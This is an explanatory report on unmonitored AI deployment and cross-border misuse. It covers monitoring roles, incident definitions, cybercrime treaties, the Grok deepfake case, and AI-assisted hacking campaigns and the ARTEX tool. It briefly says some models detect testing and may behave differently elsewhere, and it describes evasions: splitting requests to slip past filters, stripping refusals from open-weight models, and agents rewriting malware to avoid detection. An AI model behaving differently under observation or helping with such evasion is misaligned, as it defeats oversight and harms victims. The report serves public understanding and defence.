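# Unmonitored AI deployment and misuse across borders

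## What counts as deploying an AI system without monitoring?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is deployed without monitoring when nobody who could intervene is watching what it does. The system may be a chatbot, a coding tool, or a program that carries out tasks on the internet by itself. Much of this use is harmless, and some people choose it for good reasons, such as keeping medical files off another company's computers. It becomes a public concern when somebody uses such a system to commit a crime, or when the system goes wrong and no one notices in time to stop it. The company that builds the AI, the company that owns the computers, the user, and the person harmed may each be in a different country.

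### The parts of an AI system

An AI system is built around a model, a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer or a picture. Developers train a model on very many examples, adjusting the numbers inside it, called model weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model. Some companies keep their weights private, while others publish them, creating open-weight models that anyone may download, run and alter.

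A model needs other software around it before most people can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. An AI agent is a model set up to take actions by itself, such as running commands or using websites, often over many steps.

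The provider is the company that runs a model and offers access to it. The host is whoever owns the computers the model runs on. This may be the provider, a cloud company that rents out machines, or the user. Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or that block such requests.

### One request, and who could notice it

Suppose a travel company puts a chatbot on its website. The company has no model of its own, so it pays a provider for access to one. Its software connects using an access key, a kind of long password that the provider uses to identify which account to bill. When a visitor types a request, the travel company's software adds some instructions and sends the text to the provider, whose safeguards may check it. The model then generates a reply, on machines that the provider may be renting from someone else, and the reply is sent back to the visitor.

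If the visitor only wanted hotel prices, nothing further happens. But the visitor might have persuaded the chatbot to write a convincing letter that appears to come from a bank. The visitor then sends it to a stranger abroad, who may lose money. An agent can send the letter itself.

The provider is in the best position to read the exchange. Bengio and colleagues list what whoever runs a system can inspect: the user's behaviour, the text going in and out, the reasoning that some models write down before they answer, and the computations inside the model. But the provider cannot tell from the text what it is for. A fake bank letter might be fraud, or material for a course that teaches bank staff to spot fraud. The provider also cannot see what happens to the output after it leaves the system. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on accounts the company has shut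 down, describes a user who had its model, Claude, write testimony for other people to deliver at a United Nations human rights session. Anthropic found the drafts and banned the account, but it could not confirm whether the testimony ever reached its audience.

A cloud company that hosts an AI system knows who rents its machines and how heavily they are used. Bengio and colleagues describe hardware tools that can show what computations are running and for whom, though these tools cannot catch every kind of threat and some need special equipment. A host could not tell from workload and billing alone whether the system was writing a bank letter or a holiday itinerary.

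The organisation using the system, in this case the travel company, has context that the provider lacks. It knows what the chatbot is for, so a request about bank letters ought to stand out. An employer likewise knows which member of staff was using a tool and why. But an organisation has this context only for tools it knows about. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) based on three workshops and 87 papers, describes employees who have approved AI tools at work but still put some questions to a service on their personal accounts. And if the organisation is a criminal gang, it is very unlikely to report itself.

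The remaining group is outsiders, who include the victim, the victim's bank, security researchers, journalists and other AI companies. They see the damage but often don't know that AI played a part in it. The person who opens the bank letter can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one. Still, outsiders sometimes catch what the others miss. Anthropic discovered a campaign of fake grassroots political posts in Kenya only after OpenAI, a rival provider, passed on a tip. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Yan and colleagues of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure covers problems in running the services, so it doesn't measure how much misuse goes unseen, but it does suggest that automatic alarms leave large gaps even in systems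 that companies run themselves.

Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts monitoring information into data about how models are built into products and used, data from inside particular applications, and data about incidents and effects. Broadly, the provider holds the first set, the organisation using the system holds the second, and the third originates with outsiders. Combining them requires people to share data, and the NIST workshops did not settle who should do the monitoring.

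### How monitoring differs from testing and from safeguards

Developers commonly test a model before they release it, but these tests take place under controlled conditions and cover only what the testers think to try. Rao and colleagues give several reasons why testing cannot replace monitoring. The same input may produce different outputs on different days, real users behave in ways that testers did not foresee, and some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently elsewhere. Monitoring is also the only way to discover that somebody is using a model to produce ten thousand fake bank letters, since a test can only show that the model is able to write one.

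"Monitoring" is a broad term, though. Rao and colleagues use it for any measurement of a system after it has gone into at least partial operation. They divide it into six categories, which include whether the service stays up, whether it still performs as intended and whether it is secure against attack and misuse. A company can therefore monitor its system closely for slow responses but leave it unmonitored for misuse because it never looks for fraud.

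Safeguards overlap with monitoring, and Bengio and colleagues treat monitoring tools as one type of safeguard. A filter that blocks a request can also raise an alert. But a safeguard can also work without anyone learning of the attempt, as when a model refuses a request and the conversation ends. Monitoring makes someone aware of the attempt, which matters most when safeguards fail. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get harmful material by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Each step may look harmless to a filter that checks one message at a time, and the pattern is visible only to someone who reviews the whole series.

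Monitoring also requires someone who can act on the findings. Logs offer no protection if no one reads them, and neither does an alert sent to someone with no power to respond. One participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The definition of unmonitored deployment therefore refers to people able to intervene. A provider can block a reply, suspend an account or shut the system down, while an outside researcher who spots the same activity can only report it to someone with those powers.

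### Four forms of unmonitored deployment

The simplest case is a hosted service whose provider does not check how customers use it. For example, a small company might rent out an image generator and keep billing records but never check what customers make. Participants in the NIST workshops said that many organisations do not check for breaches of their terms of service, even though people can adapt a model to produce child sexual abuse material. This is the impression of people in the field, so it cannot be used to estimate how many services run this way.

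AI companies also use their own models internally, sometimes well before the public can. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that the most visible deployments are those open to outside users, and proposes research into secure ways for authorities to stay aware of internal uses that meet regulatory thresholds. A company may be monitoring its own staff and agents carefully, but outsiders currently have little means of checking.

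In another form, the provider monitors use, but the user has a false identity. During a series of break-ins, criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole AI access keys, and one attacker used a stolen key for roughly three weeks to target other organisations, including a French retail chain. Access resellers, who sell access to a provider's model without permission, also often rely on stolen accounts. The provider can still read the requests and may work out what is happening, as Anthropic eventually did. But its customer information describes someone other than the actual user, and the two may be in different countries.

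Someone who downloads an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's R1, retrains it until it stops refusing requests and runs it on a home computer is both its user and its host, so no company receives a record of what it is asked to do. Bengio and colleagues note that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them. A downloaded model can still be monitored, for example by a hospital that runs it on its own machines, reads the logs and can switch it off. The hospital may monitor it better than a distant provider would.

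Finally, people leave agents to run with no one checking them. An office worker might give an agent access to the company's email on Friday evening and look at the results on Monday. The provider may monitor the agent all weekend, but the worker, who set the task and would recognise a mistake, does not. Anthropic describes a similar case, an influence operation aimed at Iranians in which a shared agent platform stored standing instructions and kept producing content without a person directing each session. The example is imperfect because the operation also had a committee that approved material. Supervision of agents comes in degrees, and cost encourages less of it. Participants in the NIST workshops singled out long agent tasks as a strain on monitoring resources. Bengio and colleagues also point out that some decisions happen too fast for a human to review.

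The forms can also combine. When an agent runs on a downloaded model on its owner's machine while the owner is asleep, only outsiders can notice what it does.

### Misuse, accidents, incidents and hazards

None of this yet says whether a system has done any harm. For that, governments can draw on a shared vocabulary from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm must be of at least one of these kinds:

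- injury or other damage to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" but has not done so. Near misses, in which people narrowly avoid harm, therefore count as hazards. A serious incident involves death or comparably grave harm. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope using its own resources.

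The terms "misuse" and "accident" describe causes. Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm or break the law, though Perset and Aranda also include unintentional misuse. They do not define an accident, which ordinarily means harm that nobody intended, whether from a malfunction or a careless instruction.

An AI agent that manages a hospital's appointments might delete a week of bookings. If a clerk restores them from a backup before anyone misses treatment, the OECD would class the event as a hazard, because it was a near miss. If patients go untreated and become ill, it is an incident, and if one of them dies, it is a serious incident. The deletion is misuse if an intruder told the agent to do it, and an accident if the agent misread a routine instruction. The harm to patients, and therefore the OECD's category, is the same in both cases.

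An unmonitored system that has harmed no one is not an incident, but it may be a hazard. Perset and Aranda say that hazards can lie in a system's operating context as well as in its design and training, so missing oversight might count as a hazard where serious harm is plausible. An unmonitored agent with access to a hospital's records would be a strong candidate, unlike an unmonitored chatbot that recommends films.

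Other bodies define incidents and hazards differently. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm, so the rescued hospital bookings would be an incident there and a hazard for the OECD. Laws in the European Union and California use narrower terms to decide what companies must report. No one has settled whether a single fault that recurs across many separate deployments of one model counts as one incident or hundreds. Totals from different collections don't measure the same thing, so they should not be added together or compared directly.

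Near misses are the hardest of these events to learn about. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk fields collect them systematically, but that no widely adopted system does so for AI. Unlike a completed fraud, which leaves a victim who may complain, a near miss often gives nobody a reason to report it. If the provider, the host and the user were not monitoring, there may be no record of it.

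## Why can one country not contain the harm?

Even when someone notices that an AI system is causing harm, the victim's government may have no authority over anyone who could stop it. If the sender of the fake bank letter, the provider and the victim are in three different countries, police in the victim's country cannot arrest the sender or search the provider's records, and the other two governments have no victim of their own to protect.

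### Making laws for people abroad

A state can pass laws about what people do abroad, but it can rarely enforce them there without the other state's help. Britain's Online Safety Act covers services that people in Britain use, even if the company behind them is overseas. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter from the regulator Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) reports that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines totalling over £7 million on 11 providers by 6 October 2026. Two of the providers had paid a combined £135,000, under 2% of the total.

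If a company has property in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send in bailiffs. Otherwise it has to find people and assets abroad and hope that a foreign court will recognise the British judgment. Some companies have deliberately registered in places where they have to disclose little about themselves. Ofcom is still pursuing the debts. Most of the fines were for small online services, so they don't show how AI companies behave, but a small AI provider with no British assets would be just as hard to collect from.

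A government can also try to restrict a service within its own borders. Ofcom can ask a court to block a site or cut off its British income, but only while the site is breaking the rules. Griffiths points out that a service can avoid the order by shutting out British users, then easily reopen to them later. Blocking an AI image generator may stop people in Britain from using it, but it doesn't stop users in other countries from uploading photographs of people in Britain.

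Other governments may also object to the attempt. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. One of the breaches concerned the blue checkmarks on user accounts, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). In September 2026 the United States asked to support X's challenge in court. A senior official quoted in the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. The fine had nothing to do with AI, but the argument about jurisdiction would apply equally to an AI provider.

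### Evidence held in another country

Investigators must identify who was using the system before they can prosecute anyone, and the records may be abroad. The usual route is mutual legal assistance, in which one government formally asks another to collect evidence under its own laws. Officials in the second country check the request, may need a court's approval, and may lack suitable powers. By the end of 2025, 54% of states had specific powers over electronic evidence broadly in place, according to a Council of Europe count in CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. Many others rely on general rules about search and seizure.

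Often one request is not enough. The provider's records might show only that the user connected through a rented machine in another country. Investigators then have to send a second request there, which they could not have known to send earlier. An automated attack can be over long before that request arrives. The attacker with the stolen AI access key, for example, was active for only about three weeks.

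### The two cybercrime treaties

Governments have written two treaties to make this cooperation easier. The older is the Convention on Cybercrime, or Budapest Convention. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted it in 2001, and it took effect in 2004. According to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*, members must criminalise a set list of acts in their own law. This matters because a state is unlikely to help investigate something it does not consider a crime. The convention also set up a network of contact points that take urgent requests at any hour. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June 2026.

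A newer addition, the Second Additional Protocol, would remove some of the delay. Digital Watch's *Council of Europe adopts second additional protocol on electronic evidence* describes its main tools, which include rapid help in emergencies and ways for investigators to get subscriber data, such as the name on an account, from service providers in other countries. This data would be less useful against someone with a stolen or false identity. The protocol opened for signature in May 2022, but by June 2026 only Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia had ratified it, formally agreeing to be bound. Another 48 states had signed without ratifying.

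The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime is an attempt at similar cooperation on a global scale. Its signatories include China and Russia, which are outside the Budapest Convention. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and 72 states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories by 4 December 2026. The United States was not among them. Only three states had ratified the convention, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

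The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* reproduces the reservations each attached. Qatar does not accept Articles 14 to 16, which cover child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Other states could not rely on those articles in their dealings with Qatar, though the reservation does not make any of these acts legal there.

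Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, note that the convention's wording is neutral about technology, so it can cover a listed crime committed with AI. China has proposed adding an offence of deliberately spreading false information using AI, and Russia has proposed one of criminal use of AI, along with wider surveillance powers. The European Union and Britain first want proof of a gap in existing law. Anjum and Abdalla share that caution, because the treaty will shape police powers and affect privacy and free expression.

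Even if every state joined both treaties, they would mainly help police investigate crimes that somebody had already noticed. They do not require anyone to monitor AI systems, and they would largely not cover an accident in which nobody committed a crime.

### Who pays for monitoring, and who benefits

A government that can monitor the AI companies on its territory may still decide that doing so isn't worth the money. In an invented example, monitoring costs a country 10 and prevents harm of 40, but only 15% of that harm, or 6, would have fallen on the country's own residents. The government would be paying 10 to save them 6, so it does not monitor, although the world as a whole would have gained 30.

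This assumes that the government knows the figures, pays the whole cost, gives no weight to harm abroad and gets nothing from other countries in return. Real governments also care about their reputation and their trading partners. With these costs, the government would gain from monitoring if more than a quarter of the harm fell on its own residents, so a country with many potential victims has more reason to monitor than a small one whose data centres serve customers elsewhere.

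Other countries could pay the first country to monitor. They would gain 34 from the monitoring, and any payment over 4 would make it worthwhile for the first country. Alternatively, many countries in the same position could all agree to monitor. Each would then pay 10 and avoid 40 in harm on average, a gain of 30. But a country that quietly stopped while the rest carried on would save 10 and suffer only 6 more in harm, raising its gain from 30 to 34. Each country would therefore want a way to check that the others were still monitoring.

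### Moving to the least watchful provider

Strict monitoring in one country can also send bad actors to another. Suppose that five providers each have a 90% chance of refusing a particular bad actor, and that their decisions are independent. If the actor tries all five, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The actor therefore has about a 41% chance of being accepted by at least one provider.

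Now suppose that one detection bars the actor everywhere. The first provider catches the actor nine times out of ten, and the actor then cannot try another provider, so the chance of stopping them is at least 0.9. It is exactly 0.9 if the actor needs only one successful request, and higher if they have to make more requests, because each one is another chance to catch them.

The second figure depends on generous assumptions: every refusal counts as a detection, the warning reaches the other providers before the actor does, and the actor cannot return under a new name, though criminals who use stolen accounts often can. The calculation also leaves out the harm to a person wrongly flagged by one provider, who would lose access to all five under a shared ban.

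The 0.59 chance that all five providers refuse is also uncertain. It is higher if the same trick tends to work on every provider, because their decisions are then not independent, and lower if the actor can try each provider many times.

Providers also differ in how carefully they monitor use, and bad actors can look for the least careful. If one of the five refuses only half the time, the chance that all five refuse drops to 0.33. Even a shared ban would stop only half the actors who went to that provider first. An open-weight model altered to never refuse brings both figures down to zero, and no government can recall the copies.

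### The Grok case

Several of these problems occurred together in the winter of 2025–26. Grok, a chatbot built into X, is made by xAI, a Musk company since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. According to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), all users got tools to generate and edit images in December 2025. People soon found that they could give Grok a photograph of a real person and get back an image of that person undressed.

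Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, cite an estimate by the research group AI Forensics that the output peaked at about 6,700 nonconsensual images an hour. Most of the people pictured were women and girls. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, puts the total number of sexualised images in the millions.

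The provider was able to monitor how Grok was used, but it seems to have assigned few people to do so. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year. X had also filed three annual reports on the risks of its services, as EU law requires, but none assessed Grok. Outsiders still noticed quickly because users were posting the results in public.

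Governments reacted within days. In January 2026 Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and Ofcom opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* lists other steps from the first weeks of the year:

- The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok.
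- India demanded reports on how the company was complying with the law.
- Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop Grok from producing sexualised content.
- California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter.
- US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

In February French investigators searched X's Paris offices, widening an inquiry that had begun the year before with questions about the network's algorithms.

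The company first warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, then limited image generation to paying users. Virginia later alleged in a lawsuit that this limit "simply made that generation profitable". Later in January, X announced measures to stop users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Just Security describes the result as a block on sexualised deepfakes in places where they are illegal. Virginia alleges that users could still make them through Grok's separate app and website. The company says that it acted promptly to tighten its protections, and that it closes offenders' accounts and reports them to the police. In July it sued a user who had made sexualised images of adults and children, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026).

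France and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention, but membership did not guarantee mutual legal assistance in the French investigation of X. In April the US Justice Department refused to help, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Sultan (2026) in *US Justice Department refuses to assist French probe into Musk's X*. The department's letter called the investigation an attempt to regulate free expression through the criminal law, contrary to the US constitution. Paris prosecutors told Reuters that they knew of no such letter. Their investigation covered X's algorithms and data handling as well as the Grok images, so the refusal did not concern the images alone. Musk did not attend an interview with the prosecutors on 20 April. Davies (2026) reports in *French prosecutors reportedly escalate probe into criminal investigation of Elon Musk* that they opened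 a full criminal investigation in May.

Most of the legal action was unfinished in early December 2026. Vergnolle describes the European Commission's investigation as still open in the week that a new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Griffiths does not mention a fine against X in a letter about Ofcom's fines, written nine months after the British investigation began. In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under state consumer protection laws, and Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the allegations in both cases are unresolved. Private plaintiffs have also sued, including three teenagers in Tennessee. One of them says that abusers used photographs from her school yearbook.

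### Did national pressure work?

Just Security's article overstates its case in arguing that nobody effectively stopped Grok and that nobody could have done so without coordination between countries. The company restricted the tool within weeks, and Rankin reports that it limited image generation to paying users in response to the bans and investigations. Dupré, who is highly critical of the company, also writes that it eventually got the situation under control. X made concessions in its other European dispute as well. Lecourrier.vn's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that in July the EU accepted X's proposals for fixing the breaches behind the €120 million fine. A company with a well-known name, local offices and customers it wants to keep has a lot to lose by ignoring a large market.

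It is harder to say what any one country achieved. At least half a dozen governments were pressing xAI at once, along with journalists and the senators who wrote to the app stores. Malaysia's ban might have had little effect if no other country had objected. The United States government had the most direct power over the company, and its Justice Department refused to help the French.

The changes also left gaps that national pressure could not easily close. If Grok refuses a request only where the request is illegal, its refusal depends on where the user is. British law does not protect a woman in London if the person editing her photograph is in a country that allows it. A later change to the product also cannot bring back images that people have already saved and shared.

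Grok was a comparatively easy case because the images were public, child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, and everybody knew which company to blame. Nine of the 11 providers that Ofcom identified and fined have paid nothing. If somebody had made the same pictures at home with a downloaded model, there would have been no company to pressure, and the victims might not have known where the pictures came from.

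## How have hackers used AI against targets in other countries?

Much of what outsiders know about AI-assisted break-ins comes from companies that caught someone misusing their models, because hackers, unlike Grok's users, do not usually post their results in public. The fullest accounts are in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

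In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign, probably state-sponsored, in which AI carried out attacks with a high degree of autonomy. By September 2026, it was seeing every type of attacker it investigated, from intelligence services to individuals, use AI in this way.

Anthropic gives each group a label beginning with GTG, for "generative threat group". It chose cases that were notable and new, so they do not represent ordinary misuse. It also says little about how it found them. As Claude's provider, Anthropic could see the commands Claude ran on victims' computers, but not what the groups did with other tools.

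### Spying on Ukraine and its suppliers

The group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 targeted governments, diplomats and arms makers, especially in Ukraine. Anthropic does not say where the group's members live. One is a Russian speaker, and the group's methods and choice of targets fit Russian state espionage. Public reporting also links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Russian sponsorship is therefore likely, but Anthropic says only that the evidence is consistent with it.

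The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with others in the Middle East, Asia and North Africa. That number includes organisations that the hackers only planned to attack or examined from outside, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20.

Anthropic reports that the group stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts. It also stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built. It took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic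 lists that authority as an exception to the group's usual interest in Ukraine.

The hackers also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, which let them single out guests with ties to Ukraine. A hacker in one country could steal a traveling Ukrainian official's data through a hotel in a second country and a Wi-Fi company in a third. Microsoft had described the same hotel method in July 2026, so Anthropic is not the only source for this part of the account.

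The group used AI at every stage, from listing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A person still chose each target, but AI agents did much of the work between those decisions by themselves. They checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer did. Hackers used to lose time when their tools were detected, because they had to build new ones by hand. Anthropic argues that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, replace their tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them.

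### The Changsha group

GTG-10007 is a group of Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, in China's Hunan province. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

This case has the most specific identification of the four, but that does not establish who the work was for. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and notes that the group collected material matching state intelligence priorities, but it names no government client. Students practising for a career might leave some of the same evidence.

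The group targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies. It scouted government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, and took citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from one Southeast Asian agency. It also took student data in bulk from an education technology company, and got into a retailer's live systems and showed it could change them.

Anthropic says that the group aimed its automated tools at targets worldwide but worked hands-on only against victims inside China, so the foreign side of the operation was shallower than the total suggests. Anthropic does not explain how the Southeast Asian records fit with this account. The automated tools may have taken them without human involvement. China had victims of its own, so it had a reason to investigate. Anthropic says that it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", but does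 not say whether it told the Chinese police.

Parts of the operation kept running while the hackers were away. A lead agent split large jobs among many other agents, and the agents used saved notes to resume where they had stopped. Thirteen agents collected material on a schedule, including public pages from US military and government sites.

Other agents searched network equipment for zero-days, flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about, and found more than a dozen possible ones in one month. Anthropic does not say how many were real, but the wider effort produced working attacks on several families of equipment.

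### The ShinyHunters affiliates

The extortion group ShinyHunters steals data and threatens to publish it unless the owner pays. Anthropic tracked several sets of hackers whom it suspects of being ShinyHunters affiliates, and labelled them together as GTG-50014. They used different tools, and Anthropic grouped them because their approaches and aims were similar, which leaves some room for error. Anthropic does not say where any of them were located. One hacker, a French speaker, carelessly exposed a server's address, which may have made that person easier to trace.

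One attacker used a stolen access key to reach a French retail chain, but Anthropic says little about the other victims' countries. The hackers took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. They posted the data on a public website to force the company to pay. They also got into airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, though Anthropic does not say how many they copied. According to Anthropic, the hackers claimed they could also control electric car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

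Some hackers stole data from many businesses at once by breaking into a software company that held it. One affiliate took data belonging to roughly 200 of such a company's customers. In a separate break-in, a hacker took data from thousands of customer organisations. When the customers are in many countries, one break-in creates victims in all of them, and each government may know only about the victims in its own country.

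The affiliate who took data from the 200 customers also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep users signed in, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another case the hackers went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours, long before a government could have answered a request for evidence. The hackers often gave the AI a general goal and left it to make sense of a network they did not understand.

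Anthropic says that it detected and banned the accounts and contacted authorities and victims, but it does not say how quickly. Detection was probably not always fast, since one attacker used a stolen key for three weeks. Another attacker claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 through programs that reward people for reporting security flaws, run by two of the companies they had broken into and extorted.

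### The lone hacktivist

In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with a political cause) whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 used Claude against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and against the companies that supply their software. Anthropic attributes the whole campaign to one person but doesn't give the hacker's name or location, or the victims' countries. The hacker may have been in the same country as many of the victims, so this is the weakest of the four cases as evidence of harm across borders.

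The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. The stolen data totalled an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes and included records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from children. The hacktivist also took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns.

The hacktivist then combined the stolen data with tens of millions of records from other breaches, including national health identifiers, and built a search service on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides who runs a site. Visitors could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement. Banning the hacktivist from Claude would not have removed that service or any copies of the data.

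AI agents scouted the targets, reviewed code and compared findings from different AI models, sometimes for hours or days with little supervision. Claude also helped write and test the attack software. The hacktivist used only stolen access keys for a month of this work.

### How much the AI added

Anthropic concludes that individuals and small groups can now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The four cases make this plausible, but Anthropic has no comparison with the same hackers working without AI. One person, for example, carried out 14 break-ins with AI, but nobody knows how many they would have managed without it.

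Automation caused only part of the harm. Anthropic notes that people still chose targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. The AI mainly reduced the labour each attack needed, which makes more victims worth attacking.

Outsiders can't read the conversations behind these findings, and press coverage such as CyberScoop's repeats Anthropic's figures without confirming them. But other companies have found similar activity using different evidence.

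### Cases from Google and CrowdStrike

The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers backed by China, Iran, North Korea and Russia who used Google's Gemini models to write code, research targets and prepare deceptive emails. One hacker, whom Google has not linked to any country, used Gemini to look for specific people's email addresses and account details. Soon afterwards, Google saw the hacker send deceptive emails to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Google could therefore connect the hacker's questions to an actual attack, which providers often cannot do.

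Three months after Anthropic reported an autonomous hacking campaign, Google had not seen any state-backed group gain "breakthrough capabilities". These findings don't necessarily conflict, because each company knows most about its own models.

The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that a suspected China-linked hacker used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google also found, for the first time, a zero-day attack that it believes criminals developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, and Google thinks that its discovery may have prevented this.

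Google has "high confidence" that hackers used AI to develop that attack, but it inferred this from the code rather than observing it directly. The code contained textbook-style explanatory notes and an invented severity score. This method would miss AI use if a hacker removed such signs from the code first. Google doubts that the model was Gemini.

The security company CrowdStrike investigated an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the hacker chose the victim and asked an AI agent to find a way in, with almost no further guidance. The agent succeeded within 90 minutes. Johnson does not say where the hacker was or whether they stole anything. CrowdStrike says it is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave such decisions to AI.

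### ARTEX

In autumn 2026 several governments became concerned about ARTEX, a free program that uses an AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Its developer is a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). The engineer said the program was for authorised security testing and denied responsibility for other people's crimes. The engineer withdrew it in October, but copies continued to circulate.

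The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert from 13 November, reports that hackers had been using ARTEX, a Chinese engineer's program, worldwide since at least August. In one campaign they stole personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The country those hackers worked from is unknown. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, and the copies that investigators traced to attackers mostly ran Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's.

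The alert also described a break-in involving customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a data backup service. According to the original version, the break-in "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", meaning customers' separate accounts. Six days later, Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) carried a version that mentions only attempted sign-ins. Many of those attempts may have failed, so anyone who relied on the original version could have reported 2,250 victims when there were far fewer.

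The European Commission detected a cyberattack on its systems on 22 October. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) relays reports that payroll, leave requests and other staff services were down for more than ten days. The hackers may not have directly caused all of that disruption, because the Commission took several services offline as a precaution. The Commission found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand.

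The Commission confirmed that the attackers had used an AI tool but did not name it. POLITICO reported that the EU's cybersecurity team had identified ARTEX. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) reports that an official did not say who was responsible, and that the EU had never before reported an attack involving an AI tool. The Commission made its statement on 19 November, four weeks after it detected the attack and only after the press had reported it. It explained that publicising its defences could have made them less effective.

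### The official warnings of autumn 2026

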